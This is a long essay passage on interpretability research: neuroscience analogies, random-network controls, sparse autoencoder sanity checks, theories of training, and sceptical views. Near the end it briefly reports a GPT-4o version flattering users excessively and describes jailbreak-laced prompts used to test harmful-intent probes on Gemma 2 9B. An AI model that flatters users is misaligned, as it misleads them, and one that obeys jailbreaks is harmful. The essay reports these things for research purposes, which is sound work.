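All of these methods found something, and some of the findings were true, but none came close to the engineers' explanation. Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so their experiments never isolated one. The lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had simply repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also tested no hypothesis about the design, though someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them. Finally, they didn't look for a hierarchy.

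One can reasonably object that good neuroscientists design more careful experiments than these, and Jonas and Kording themselves call their use of the methods naive. The study shows that perfect data and standard analyses can leave a researcher without an explanation, even for a chip with a few thousand identical switches. This supports Roland's diagnosis, though it does not show that lesions and recordings are useless.

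Interpretability researchers use close counterparts of these analyses. They disable attention heads, describe neurons by the texts that activate them most, and use probes to look for known variables in the activations. They have also isolated single behaviours, as Jonas and Kording recommended, for example with matched sentences about Mary and John. This reduces the risk of finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" but does not remove it. In the circuit found with those sentences, the induction heads did a different job from the one they are named for, so a part's role in one task can be a poor guide to what it does in general.

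### Two successes

Neuroscience does have at least one celebrated mathematical theory. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the fibre's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter adds. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between zero and one, and each has its own equation for how it changes with the voltage. When the voltage rises a little, m grows quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, while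 n grows and potassium flows out, which brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these terms to experiments in which they held the voltage of a squid's giant nerve fibre at fixed levels, which prevented any pulse from travelling. Yet when they let the voltage vary freely in the equations, a pulse of about the right shape appeared. They calculated that it should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and measured 21.2 in the real fibre. Other researchers later identified the membrane channels that carry the currents, and extended the equations to other kinds of cell. This is cumulative science, but the theory explains only how a single cell produces a signal, not what the signals of many cells accomplish together.

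A recent model of the fruit fly's visual system gets closer to that. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined a wiring map with a guess about what the circuit is for. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The strength of each connection is:

strength = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

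The wiring map gave the number of synapses, and data on the cells' chemistry gave the sign. The strength per synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for all connections between the same two cell types. They also had to find two electrical properties for each type. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million in a model without the map. They found these by training the model to detect motion in video, using the methods engineers use for artificial networks and no recordings of real neurons.

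They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond more to light coming on, others to light going off. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. But the best models made some mistakes, such as giving the wrong response for a cell called Tm4 when a tiny spot of light flashed on.

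Both sources of information were necessary. With the full wiring map but random values for the unknown numbers, the model predicted responses to light and dark well but responses to motion poorly. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained models given only which types of cell connect to each other, and these predicted neural activity poorly.

Even together, the map and the task did not always lead to a single prediction. For the cell type T4c, the 50 models fell into three groups. The cell preferred upward motion in one group, which is correct, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. But the models that were right about T4c were also right about the preferences of two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9. Measuring T4c would therefore be enough to discard the wrong models and correct the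 predictions for Mi4 and Mi9. This is a good example of the kind of framework that critics find missing elsewhere in neuroscience, one in which a finding about one part changes what researchers should believe about others.

Researchers already knew that this circuit detects motion, so they could train the model to do the same. Specifying a task for most of the brain is much harder. The model also simplifies the cells and leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that alter a circuit's state.

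Moreover, this success would be trivial for an artificial network, because researchers already have the weights, know what they trained the network to do, and can read any activation directly instead of predicting it. The fly researchers' use of the finished model is more relevant. They used it to work out that T4 cells detect motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring part of the visual field. Finding a short explanation like this, which a person can follow, is the difficult part of interpretability.

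### What complete access changes

The usual reply to the comparison with neuroscience is that artificial networks are much easier to study. A researcher can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and change a single weight and then reverse the change. In brains, recordings cover a small fraction of the cells, neurons behave somewhat randomly, and damage is usually permanent. The brain is also always active, which makes it hard to separate task-related activity from background activity, whereas a transformer's activations depend only on its weights and its input.

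These are real advantages, but the simulated microprocessor had nearly all of them. It was deterministic, and Jonas and Kording could observe all of it, disable any transistor and restore it afterwards. In some ways it should have been easier to understand than a language model, because it was tiny by comparison and a small team had designed it out of modules with clear functions. No one designs the modules of a trained network, and it may not have any that are equally clear. Jonas and Kording also thought the difficulty of understanding artificial networks suggested that the brain would be hard to understand, if it learns in anything like the same way.

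A more important difference is that researchers can retrain a network from a new random start, on other data or with a different design, and see whether a finding recurs. Olsson and colleagues did this when they changed the architecture of their models to shift when induction heads formed. Neuroscientists cannot rerun evolution, and Jonas and Kording could not "retrain" their chip. People who look for a theory of training, rather than a theory of parts, rely on this advantage most.

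Researchers with access to training can also build control cases that neuroscience lacks. They can give random weights to a network with the same design as the one under study, so that it has learned nothing. If a method finds the same thing in both networks, the finding cannot be evidence of something the trained network learned. Several groups have run this check, and well-established methods have failed it.

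### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the task. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance unless the analysis corrects for their number. The study contributed to a broader reform of statistical practice in neuroscience.

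*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers took BERT, a model from 2018, gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive or negative. Without a correction for the number of tests, many correlations passed the usual threshold for significance. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance, although the model had not been trained.

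A standard correction would remove such correlations, but it would not remove the probe's success, which is not a statistical accident. A network with random weights scrambles its input but does not erase it. If a review contains the word "terrible", some trace of it survives in the activations, and a probe can learn to use that trace. Beating chance therefore shows only that the information was in the text. To show that the trained network has done something with that information, a probe must do better on the trained network than on random ones.

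The paper turns this into a test. The researchers run the same method on B random networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

They tried the test on three findings of a familiar kind. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already present in the numbers for each token before the first layer.

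The last test concerned an earlier finding that language models represent where places are in the world. In Pythia-160m, a small model, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the token embeddings of their names alone, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 is a perfect prediction). Random layers gradually degraded this information, and R² fell to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers improved it slightly, and in the last layers their advantage over the random ones was far too large to be chance. These results support a weaker version of the finding, that the model's layers add some information about location to what is largely already in the embeddings.

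*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such controls, because each rules out a different alternative:

- *Randomise all the weights* to see whether any network with this design would give the same result.
- *Randomise only one block* to see whether the result depends on what that block has learned.
- *Rotate the activations at random* to see whether the result depends on the particular neurons or only on the geometry of the whole layer.
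- *Use a partly trained version* to see whether the result appears before the network has learned the task.
- *Shuffle the labels* to see whether the method can find a pattern where none exists.

Several of these controls take no more computation than a single run of the network, and 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and how far it applies. It does not claim that controls will solve everything, since a circuit may pass them all while a different circuit explains the same behaviour just as well. The paper describes this as a deeper problem than false positives.

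### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

The most discussed result of this kind comes from Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained token embeddings, while others had random embeddings too. As a further control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

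They scored the SAE features with a common automatic method. A language model receives an explanation of a feature, along with texts in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The explanation counts as good if the model judges correctly. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Only the control with random noise scored near chance. A researcher who saw only the average scores could easily have concluded that an untrained network was full of meaningful features.

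The features themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. H is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as the feature responds to more. H generally stayed low in the random networks but rose in later layers of the trained ones, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score, but it shows only that the network received the word.

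Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks give such tidy features. The first is that language is already sparse, because any given word or topic is absent from most texts, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. The second is that random layers may strengthen it. Experiments with small artificial examples gave some support to both ideas. The result may not hold for every kind of data, since in earlier work on transformers that play chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

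This evidence counts against the scores more than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture things in trained networks that random ones lack. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with random networks and develop direct measures of how abstract a feature is. But many papers have used these same scores to argue that their features are real, so the evidence for those features is weaker than it looked.

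Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead of the network. They studied trained language models, but fixed part of the SAE at random values or let it move only a little during training. These crippled SAEs came close to normal ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Restricted SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
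| Automatic score for explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the restrictions still lets an SAE learn a good deal. It required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. Even so, researchers had taken high scores on these tests as a sign that an SAE had found the network's own features, and normal and restricted SAEs score nearly the same.

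Korznikov and colleagues also followed Jonas and Kording's advice to neuroscientists and tested the method on a system where they knew the answer. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features encoded in 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real networks, four leading types of SAE each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while one of the other types found 3 of the 3,200.

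## The view that a unifying theory must come from the study of training

Controls like these can weed out false findings but don't show how the remaining findings fit together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because it has a growing collection of results and little agreement on a framework for them. Some researchers doubt that describing trained networks, however carefully, will produce such a framework. They expect to find the common principles in training, which formed all of these networks.

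### Short code, long networks

The code that trains a network to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn how it works in an ordinary course. But no one can explain how the millions of weights in the resulting network distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) starts from this contrast. Kording also worked on the microprocessor study.

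Lillicrap and Kording argue that, so far, people have understood a system only when they could describe it briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

They expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from any principle. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. A network that learns such facts has to store them. Researchers had not easily compressed networks for a standard image-recognition task below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not understand the compressed versions.

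So Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the architecture, the objective that training optimises, and the learning rule, all of which can be described briefly. Someone who knows these can build a network for a new task, whereas trained weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform. They also advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already asked what would count as understanding a network whose wiring, activity, learning rule and entire training history were known.

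This is a good argument against expecting a complete and short description of a large network, but a weaker one against expecting a long, well-organised description. The facts about balloons may be irreducible, but the network could still store and retrieve facts about every object in the same way. The recipe is short only if one leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree no one can convey briefly. Someone who knows the recipe still does not know which features a particular network has learned.

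However, networks can be hard to understand even when their tasks don't involve a complicated world. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have studied tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. According to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), the largest one they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have not managed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

Lillicrap and Kording also proposed a test of whether someone has found the right language for describing trained networks. The right language should let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The hand-set curve detectors pass this test for a few neurons. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (November 2026), Toumbourou had the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for reading handwritten digits, with no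 fitting or searching allowed. Claude relied on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning, and Toumbourou found much the same in a Go-playing network that GPT-6 Astra had written. AI models can therefore write small networks directly, but these two did so without using a new account of what training produces.

### A mechanics of learning

The most developed proposal for a theory of training comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the theory *learning mechanics*, because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through ordinary space. The basic equation of motion is gradient descent:

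θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the network's error on its training task, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Researchers know this equation exactly and can measure every quantity in it. Training is hard to understand because of the number of weights and the way they interact.

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics:

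| Line of evidence | Example from neural networks | Example from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which the mathematics becomes simpler | Layers with infinitely many neurons | Gas laws derived for infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Error falls as a power of model size, data and computation | Kepler's laws |
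| Rules for the settings of a system | Learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones | The number that predicts whether a fluid will flow smoothly |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar internal representations in different networks | Different materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

The evidence varies in how much it concerns a network's parts. One of the experimental laws is precise but doesn't describe any feature or circuit. It concerns *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the error curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. In a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance x from the bottom to (1 − ηλ)x, so if λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers compute each step from the whole dataset, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays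 there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops at that value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

Work on very wide networks is more relevant to interpretability. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from a 2019 paper by Chizat and colleagues, in which a "student" network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. This one setting, chosen before training, determined whether someone cataloguing the student's neurons would find learned features in three clear groups or something close to the random starting weights.

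Simon and colleagues set seven aims for the theory. It should be:

- *fundamental*, so that it starts from the equations of training and eventually explains any assumptions it makes along the way;
- *mathematical*, with unambiguous statements about quantities;
- *predictive*, with claims that simple experiments can check;
- *comprehensive*, so that one picture covers training, internal representations and final weights, though not in every detail;
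- *intuitive*, because its purpose is insight rather than technical difficulty;
- *useful* for choosing settings, designing datasets and making AI safer;
- *humble* about where it stops working.

They acknowledge that such a theory is far off. Theory plays little part in the everyday practice of deep learning, and no one can yet reliably calculate from first principles how fast error will fall as models grow. They also expect the theory to break down for many small or hand-crafted networks. This could limit its ability to unify interpretability, since researchers have understood circuits best in small models.

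### Why a two-layer network learns strong patterns first

The clearest example of what such a theory can do is the *deep linear network*, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions. With two layers, its output is:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The two tables of weights multiply into one, so the network can compute only what a single layer could. But Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations of training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* and showed that the network learns very differently from a single layer.

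Suppose a network has to learn about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input, which is 1 for that item and 0 for the others. There are eight outputs:

- Four outputs, such as "can move", should be 1 for the animals and −1 for the plants.
- Two outputs, such as "has feathers", should be 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants.
- Two outputs, such as "has bark", should be 1 for the oak, −1 for the rose and 0 for the animals.

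These data contain three patterns, each with a strength s. In general, s is a singular value of the table that relates inputs to outputs. In this example, it is the square root of the sum of the pattern's squared targets. The animal–plant pattern has 16 targets of 1 or −1, so s = √16 = 4. The canary–salmon and oak–rose patterns each have four such targets, so s = √4 = 2.

Let a be the strength of the connection from a pattern's inputs to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from the hidden layer to its outputs. The product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and training is complete when u = s. With a suitable unit of time, gradient descent gives:

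da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, these combine into:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor (s − u) is the remaining error. The factor u is there because each layer depends on the other: while b is close to zero, changing a has almost no effect on the output, so a barely changes. Learning therefore starts slowly and speeds up, and at first u grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. A pattern that is twice as strong grows at twice the rate. The time it takes to learn half of a pattern is:

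t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

If u starts at u₀ = 0.001, this is 1.04 for the animal–plant pattern and 1.90 for the other two. The share of each pattern that the network has learned develops as follows:

| Time | Animal–plant pattern (s = 4) | Canary–salmon pattern (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 99% |

At time 1.5, the network's output for the canary is 0.98 on "can move" but only 0.17 on "has feathers". A network with one layer of weights would not go through this stage. Its equation is du/dt = s − u, so starting from zero it learns half of every pattern by time 0.69, whether the pattern is strong or weak.

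The solution also predicts activations in the hidden layer. At time 1, the canary's activations are about four times as far from the oak's as from the salmon's. This ratio falls to 1.2 by the end of training, because the network has learned to tell the two animals apart. The network forms broad categories first and then divides them. *Neural networks* (2023) notes that children's concepts develop in a similar progression, which deep linear networks reproduce.

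The size of the hidden layer also limits what a network learns. Saxe and colleagues' analysis implies that a small hidden layer keeps only as many of the strongest patterns as it has neurons, so a network with one hidden neuron would end up with only the animal–plant pattern. The tiny network used to study superposition behaved this way when its features were common. When the features were rare, it represented them with overlapping directions, which the linear theory cannot explain because they depend on a nonlinear function.

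The theory also doesn't predict what any single neuron will do. The patterns can occupy any set of perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, and the random starting weights determine which. Two researchers who trained this network separately could describe its individual neurons quite differently, but they would find the same distances between items.

All of this assumes uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights and patterns that do not interfere with each other at the start. Saxe and colleagues dropped the last assumption in simulations with 32 items arranged in a five-level tree, and the equations still fitted reasonably well. They found that the equations also fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, but warned that this probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on the linear solutions to study networks that replace negative sums with zero. Several other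 nonlinear cases have solutions, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework covers them.

### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of neural networks, with interpretability as the biology. They do not expect it to replace interpretability. They write that a quantitative theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, since no one can write down an equation that distinguishes dogs from cats in a photograph. Interpretability can address such questions but remains largely qualitative.

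The first thing they think theory can supply is a mathematical examination of four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without proof:

- Features correspond to directions in a network's activations.
- Features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are combinations of simpler ones.

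A theory could show when each assumption follows from the data and the training process, and when it fails. It could also explain why mechanisms form at all. Simon and colleagues hope that training will explain networks as evolution explains anatomy, and they borrow the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, points out that this remark leaves out how natural selection's trial-and-error learning produces a circuit. A theory of training would likewise have to explain how training produces circuits in networks.

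In return, interpretability gives theorists phenomena to explain and a better idea of which structure in the data matters. They have often worked with highly artificial data, and discoveries inside networks give them more realistic targets. Theorists have built models of how induction heads form and of the periodic features that networks learn for modular addition. Findings about circuits may also improve training. *Easing Optimization Paths* (2025) used such findings to design a curriculum that made learning more efficient in a controlled setting.

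Other evidence also suggests that the conditions of training shape the parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training and found small circuits that were often easy to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that changes meant to help the deeper layers of vision networks learn also made their neurons much easier to understand. This effect on the neurons was unintended, but a mature theory of training should have predicted it.

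### Averages and particular circuits

Much of learning mechanics concerns averages over many weights and examples. Work on infinitely wide networks often describes neurons as a population rather than individually. One can reasonably doubt that this approach will ever explain something like the heads that keep track of Mary and John.

Lillicrap and Kording had raised a similar doubt about brains. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and some neuroscientists hope for an equally compact account of the brain. But the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry the effects of everything the animal has experienced. The parts of a trained network seem more like neurons than atoms, since swapping the weights of two attention heads in different layers would normally damage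 the model.

Simon and colleagues reply to two versions of this complaint. The first is that a low-level theory will miss what matters about a model's behaviour. They answer that networks need a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that interpretability, the biology, can connect the other two. The second is that theorists understand only very primitive systems. Simon and colleagues answer that knowledge of basic building blocks can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. For example, engineers already use theory to transfer settings from small models to large ones.

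The point about particular circuits is largely conceded in these replies. If the division of labour works, researchers will learn from theory which kinds of mechanism can form and under what conditions, but they will still have to examine each network to see which ones did. Theory could then unify the findings as evolution unifies anatomy, although anatomists still have to dissect. The requirement for two attention layers in induction heads is a small example. It rules out induction heads in models with fewer attention layers, but it doesn't identify the heads in any particular model.

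### What gradient descent acts on

For this to work, researchers must be able to state a finding about a circuit in terms that a theory of training can use. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph", or connected part of the network, but in practice its boundaries depend a good deal on the researcher's choices. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers choose a dataset, a measure of the behaviour and the kind of unit to examine, then use interventions to find the units involved.

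Gradient descent changes every weight according to the error on the training data and involves none of these choices. GPT-2's training never separately measured the preference for "Mary" over "John" that Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit. The induction heads in that circuit also help predict repeated text of all kinds, so training adjusted them for many tasks at once. There is no obvious sense in which training selected the circuit as a unit.

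*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay from November, began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent. CarolusRenniusVitellius had thought of circuits in Darwinian terms, as units that compete and survive during training, and had assumed that only their boundaries remained to be defined. But this picture gives very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent with one another. CarolusRenniusVitellius now thinks that these apparent details are the main problem, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of, whether or not the Darwinian comparison is any good.

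The deep linear network shows what a solution might look like, because there gradient descent does act on well-defined units. Each pattern has its own path through the hidden layer, and under the assumptions above, that path grows at a rate that depends only on the pattern's strength. But these paths are not subgraphs of neurons. A single hidden neuron usually carries part of several patterns, so dividing the network into groups of neurons would not separate the units in which it learned.

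CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests first looking for the things that training selects together and then defining circuits from them, but offers this only as an incomplete synthesis. Simon and colleagues likewise list a formal definition of features, circuits and mechanisms among the open problems they expect a theory of training to solve within the next decade.

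## The view that a complete account is out of reach or not needed

Some researchers think that no compact mechanistic account of a large network exists, in which case neither a catalogue of parts nor a theory of training will produce one. Others claim more modestly that findings can be valuable even if they never add up to an understanding of the network. One can hold the second view without the first. For example, doctors have used drugs that worked for reasons nobody knew, and some of those reasons later turned out to be simple.

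### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a compact account is probably impossible. They regard a large network as a complex system, in which many weak, nonlinear connections join a huge number of components. Scientists seldom explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without following each molecule. People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often doesn't know why.

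Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that the kind of explanation researchers want, one short enough for a person to keep in mind, is unlikely to capture what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation they imagine is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, a billion times shorter. If so little text were enough, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

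Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a network's complexity exists to handle exceptions, where no simple rule gives the right answer. A short explanation could still cover the typical cases, but if it leaves out the exceptions, it is of little use for safety, because the danger often lies in unusual cases.

The argument about length resembles Lillicrap and Kording's and, like theirs, does not rule out a long, well-organised description. The argument about exceptions is harder to answer, because someone who uses such a description to look up how a network handles one kind of request also needs to know that no exception elsewhere in it overrides the entry.

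Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a record of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- *Feature visualisation* generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, and many of the images are too strange to interpret.
- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
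- *Top-activating sentences* seemed to reveal what a neuron in BERT responded to. In 2021, researchers found that the pattern vanished when they took the sentences from a different dataset.
- *Circuit analysis* of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months in 2023 and identified components involved in one task. They did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- *Sparse autoencoders* did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

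They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". These failures are real, and saliency maps failed the same kind of check that the automatic scores for SAE features later failed. But the evidence is mostly a list of methods, and it leaves out findings that have held up, such as curve detectors and the copying done by induction heads. Even in a healthy field, researchers would abandon some methods after testing them.

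Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start at a higher level, with *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change what the model does. They have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

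Representation engineers may be right to study larger patterns, but doing so does not by itself make findings add up to an understanding. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have equations that connect pressure, temperature and wind. Representation engineers have no comparable equations connecting honesty with the other properties they study, so they too could end up with only a longer list of findings.

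### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Potts (2025) replies to several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including those who think interpretability is impossible. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on living things. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed. Standard analyses failed to explain the simulated microprocessor, which was also closed and deterministic.

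Other sceptics think AI is a branch of engineering that can advance by trial and error. Potts thinks this is like structural engineers saying that they do not need models of wind. Some also say that interpretability has not improved any models, and Potts responds with examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image networks to find a network that set a record on a standard test. The discovery of induction heads led to better *state-space models*, an alternative to the transformer.

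Potts's definition of interpretability also includes informal studies of how models behave, such as the work on word positions that helped models handle very long texts. A definition this broad makes it almost certain that interpretability has helped. Sceptics doubt that finding features and circuits is the best way to study a model, but few deny that looking carefully at one is useful.

On safety, Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run but concedes having no success story to point to. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one identified a circuit that caused the flattery. If their own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in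 the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The most detailed case for doing without a complete account comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had once pursued one. The team's two main goals had been to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported what happened when they tried SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was not possible before.

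The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. To make this difficult, the researchers added *jailbreaks* to some harmful prompts and turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Jailbreaks are pieces of text that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

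They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter. The results went the other way:

| What the probe could use | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
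|---|---|---|
| The model's activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The original SAE's reconstruction of them | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| A reconstruction by an SAE with extra training on chats | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than with the activations |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse, though close in some cases |

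The scores in the first row are AUROCs, where 1.0 is perfect. The two reconstruction rows suggest that SAEs lose information about harmful intent, and that the loss matters mostly when prompts are unfamiliar. Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. These SAEs may instead have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. They may also have represented misleading clues as clearly as real ones.

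The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the two sets of prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the ordinary probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such problems about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but that the advantage disappeared whenever the team worked hard on a simpler alternative.

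Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research, though they still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. They acknowledged that no single negative result proved much, but thought that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks where they outperform other methods should not be so hard to find.

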